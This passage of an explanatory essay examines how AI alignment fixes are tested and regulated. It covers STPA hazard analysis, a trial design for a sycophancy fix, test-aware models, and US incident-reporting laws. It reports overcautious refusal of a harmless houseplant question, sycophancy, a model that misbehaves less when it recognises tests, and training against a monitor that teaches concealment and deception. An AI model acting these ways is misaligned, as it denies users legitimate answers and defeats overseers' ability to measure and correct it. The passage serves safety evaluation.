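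The same steps would apply to the chatbot that won't tell a parent which houseplants are poisonous. The trigger is a question about poison. The mechanism is training that tied refusal to the topic rather than to the questioner's purpose, and the effect is that the parent gets no answer. The corrective action might be more training, which someone should then check for new side effects.

Mui and colleagues tried their categories on five illustrative cases, and two reviewers agreed on all five. But both reviewers had helped write the framework, and the exercise did not test whether such reviews prevent harm. OpenAI's published account of the GPT‑4o update is a similar review of one dramatic case. Companies would learn more if they also reviewed fixes that failed testing and never reached the public.

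Engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards before anything goes wrong. Researchers at MIT developed it from Leveson's theory of system safety. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes it as a four-step method. Engineers define the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each one could happen.

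Take the coding agent whose monitor blocks destructive commands. Dobbe lists four ways in which a control action such as blocking can go wrong:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The monitor lets the agent delete customer records |
| The action is itself unsafe | The monitor blocks an urgent security update |
| The timing is wrong | The monitor steps in when half the records have gone |
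| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The monitor stays off after someone restarts the server |

The engineers who approve the agent's changes are controllers too, so analysts also have to ask why they might approve a dangerous one. A likely reason is that they believe the monitor catches everything. Analysts can therefore use STPA to identify possible risk compensation before it happens, though they can't use it to predict how common it will be.

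*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA, a structured method of hazard analysis, to a proposed safety argument for an AI system and found causes of accidents that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius also noted that the leading AI companies did not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. Finding more hazards is useful but isn't evidence of fewer accidents.

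According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the main obstacle is the amount of skilled work involved. AI can do some of that work, but the paper applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and found hazards in the tool. For example, the tool might email a report with unresolved errors.

### A plan for testing a sycophancy fix

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop agreeing with users' false beliefs. It could tell the model not to be sycophantic, but *SWAY* (2026) found that such an instruction often did little and made some models more sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) suggests giving user satisfaction less weight in training when it conflicts with a correction the user needs. The company decides to test this change.

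Engineers first train two copies of the model, one of them as a control, from the same starting point, on the same conversations and for the same length of time. They change only the weight given to user satisfaction. They repeat the comparison three times, because chance can make the same fix work in one training run and fail in another.

The main outcome is the share of people who still hold a false belief after the conversation. For early tests, the company uses a surrogate measure that is easier to count, which is how often the model agrees with false claims. A model could disagree so clumsily that nobody believes it, so the company then randomly assigns volunteers to one of the two models and measures the main outcome. If 30% of people keep a false belief with the control model and 25% with the new one, a trial with about 1,250 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the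 difference.

Three balancing measures cover side effects that earlier sycophancy fixes have had:

| Balancing measure | Test | Largest acceptable change |
|---|---|---|
| Response to good evidence | Give the model strong evidence that its answer is wrong | 3 points fewer justified changes |
| Warmth | Ask people to judge replies to upset users, without knowing which model wrote them | 2 points more cold replies |
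| Ordinary accuracy | Ask factual and mathematical questions with no pressure, and count needless uncertainty as a failure | 1 point fewer correct answers |

The test of evidence needs care because a sycophantic model can pass it. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a simulated user suggest the right answer while admitting to being unsure, so a model that agreed with everyone would get a perfect score. Asking one model to reason step by step made it accept 75% of these suggestions, but the same approach was poor at reducing sycophancy.

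Shapira and colleagues argue that changing an answer should count as justified if the evidence supports the change, whether or not the new answer is correct. The company therefore includes weak evidence for right answers and strong evidence for wrong ones. A model that judges evidence well should often resist the weak evidence and accept the strong, even though this will sometimes make it less accurate.

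The company keeps its final tests out of training. Engineers use one set of questions to choose between versions of the fix, while a separate team holds a second set and uses it only once. The second set varies the model's role and how openly users reveal that they are vulnerable. It also includes topics and phrases from the training data, to check whether the fix has only hidden the fault.

If the new model passes, the company gives it to 1% of users and checks the results at five fixed times over two weeks. Under its stopping rule, the company restores the old model if any balancing measure passes its limit, or if the new model gives dangerous advice that the control model doesn't give in the same conversation. The company can act on weaker evidence of harm than it would accept as evidence of benefit, because a missed harm would reach every user, while a false alarm would only delay the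 update.

The fix can stay within the limits and still not be worthwhile. Suppose that in every 1,000 conversations it prevents 50 false beliefs, but also makes the model reject 12 justified corrections and give 10 cold replies. If a rejected correction is as bad as a false belief and a cold reply is half as bad, the harm equals 17 false beliefs and the offset is 17/50, or 0.34. The company should publish those weights so that others can recalculate the offset with their own.

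Six months later, when the company trains its next model, it makes one copy without the fix. If people are no more likely to keep false beliefs with that copy than with the fixed one, the company can drop the fix and avoid its side effects. If the problem returns, the fix is still useful, but the company has learned that the cause remains. The company also compares the side effects with those in the first trial, since some fixes do more harm over time.

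### How models differ from patients

Patients differ, so a drug trial needs enough of them for their differences to average out. An AI developer can apply a fix to one of two identical copies of a model and compare their answers. If 40 answers out of 1,000 change, someone can read all 40 pairs. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so the developer has to ask each question several times, but this is easier than recruiting patients.

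An exact comparison using a thousand questions can show very precisely what a fix did to one model, but not what it would do to another. It is more like a thousand measurements of one patient than a trial with a thousand patients. To learn what a type of fix generally does, developers need to test it across several models and training runs.

A developer can also withdraw a fix more completely than a doctor can. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT‑4o, whereas stopping an antibiotic may not repair a damaged kidney. But restoring the earlier model doesn't undo what people did on the advice of the withdrawn version, and a developer can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

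AI fixes are also harder to study because a developer may replace its model within months, whereas doctors can gather evidence about the same drug for decades. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues for trials that continue while a model changes, instead of testing one frozen version. Developers would still need to keep some tests the same across versions, or they could miss a harm that grows slowly.

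A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations and unrecognised tests, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 2.5%. If a fix only raises the share of tests it recognises to 90%, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%. The fix will seem to have removed four-fifths of the misbehaviour, but the rate in real conversations will still be 5%.

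Comparing copies wouldn't expose this mistake, because only the treated copy has become better at recognising tests. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations. They can also measure whether the fault becomes less common in real use after release, instead of relying on test scores.

### Would the new laws catch harm caused by a fix?

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's governor signed the final changes to its law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the reporting deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates for Illinois:

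| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028, for large developers |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define these incidents in the same way. The definition covers four events:

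- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack with little human supervision, or evading control. All three laws concentrate on the most severe harms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

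Most known side effects of alignment fixes fall outside this definition. A developer wouldn't have to report a fix that made its chatbot flatter people, refuse harmless questions or reject good evidence, even if it affected millions of conversations. The definition would almost certainly not have covered the GPT‑4o update.

The most likely exception is a fix that teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour. If training against a monitor led a model to deceive its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer would have to report it even if nobody had been hurt. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. But the developer would first have to discover the deception, which is harder when the model has learned to hide it.

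Outsiders might learn little about fixes even from a reported case. The California and New York reports must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. They don't have to include whether a recent fix contributed. The states will publish yearly summaries without naming companies. These summaries can't supply a failure rate for fixes, because the laws don't require anyone to count the fixes that worked.

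The Illinois audit could do more, though only indirectly. Under an earlier version of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. The developer must explain in its framework how it applies safeguards against catastrophic risk and how it reviews whether they are adequate. If it promised in the framework to test each of these safeguards for side effects, the auditor could report that it had skipped those tests. But that version doesn't require this promise, so a developer that never mentions side effects could pass the audit while a fix was doing harm.
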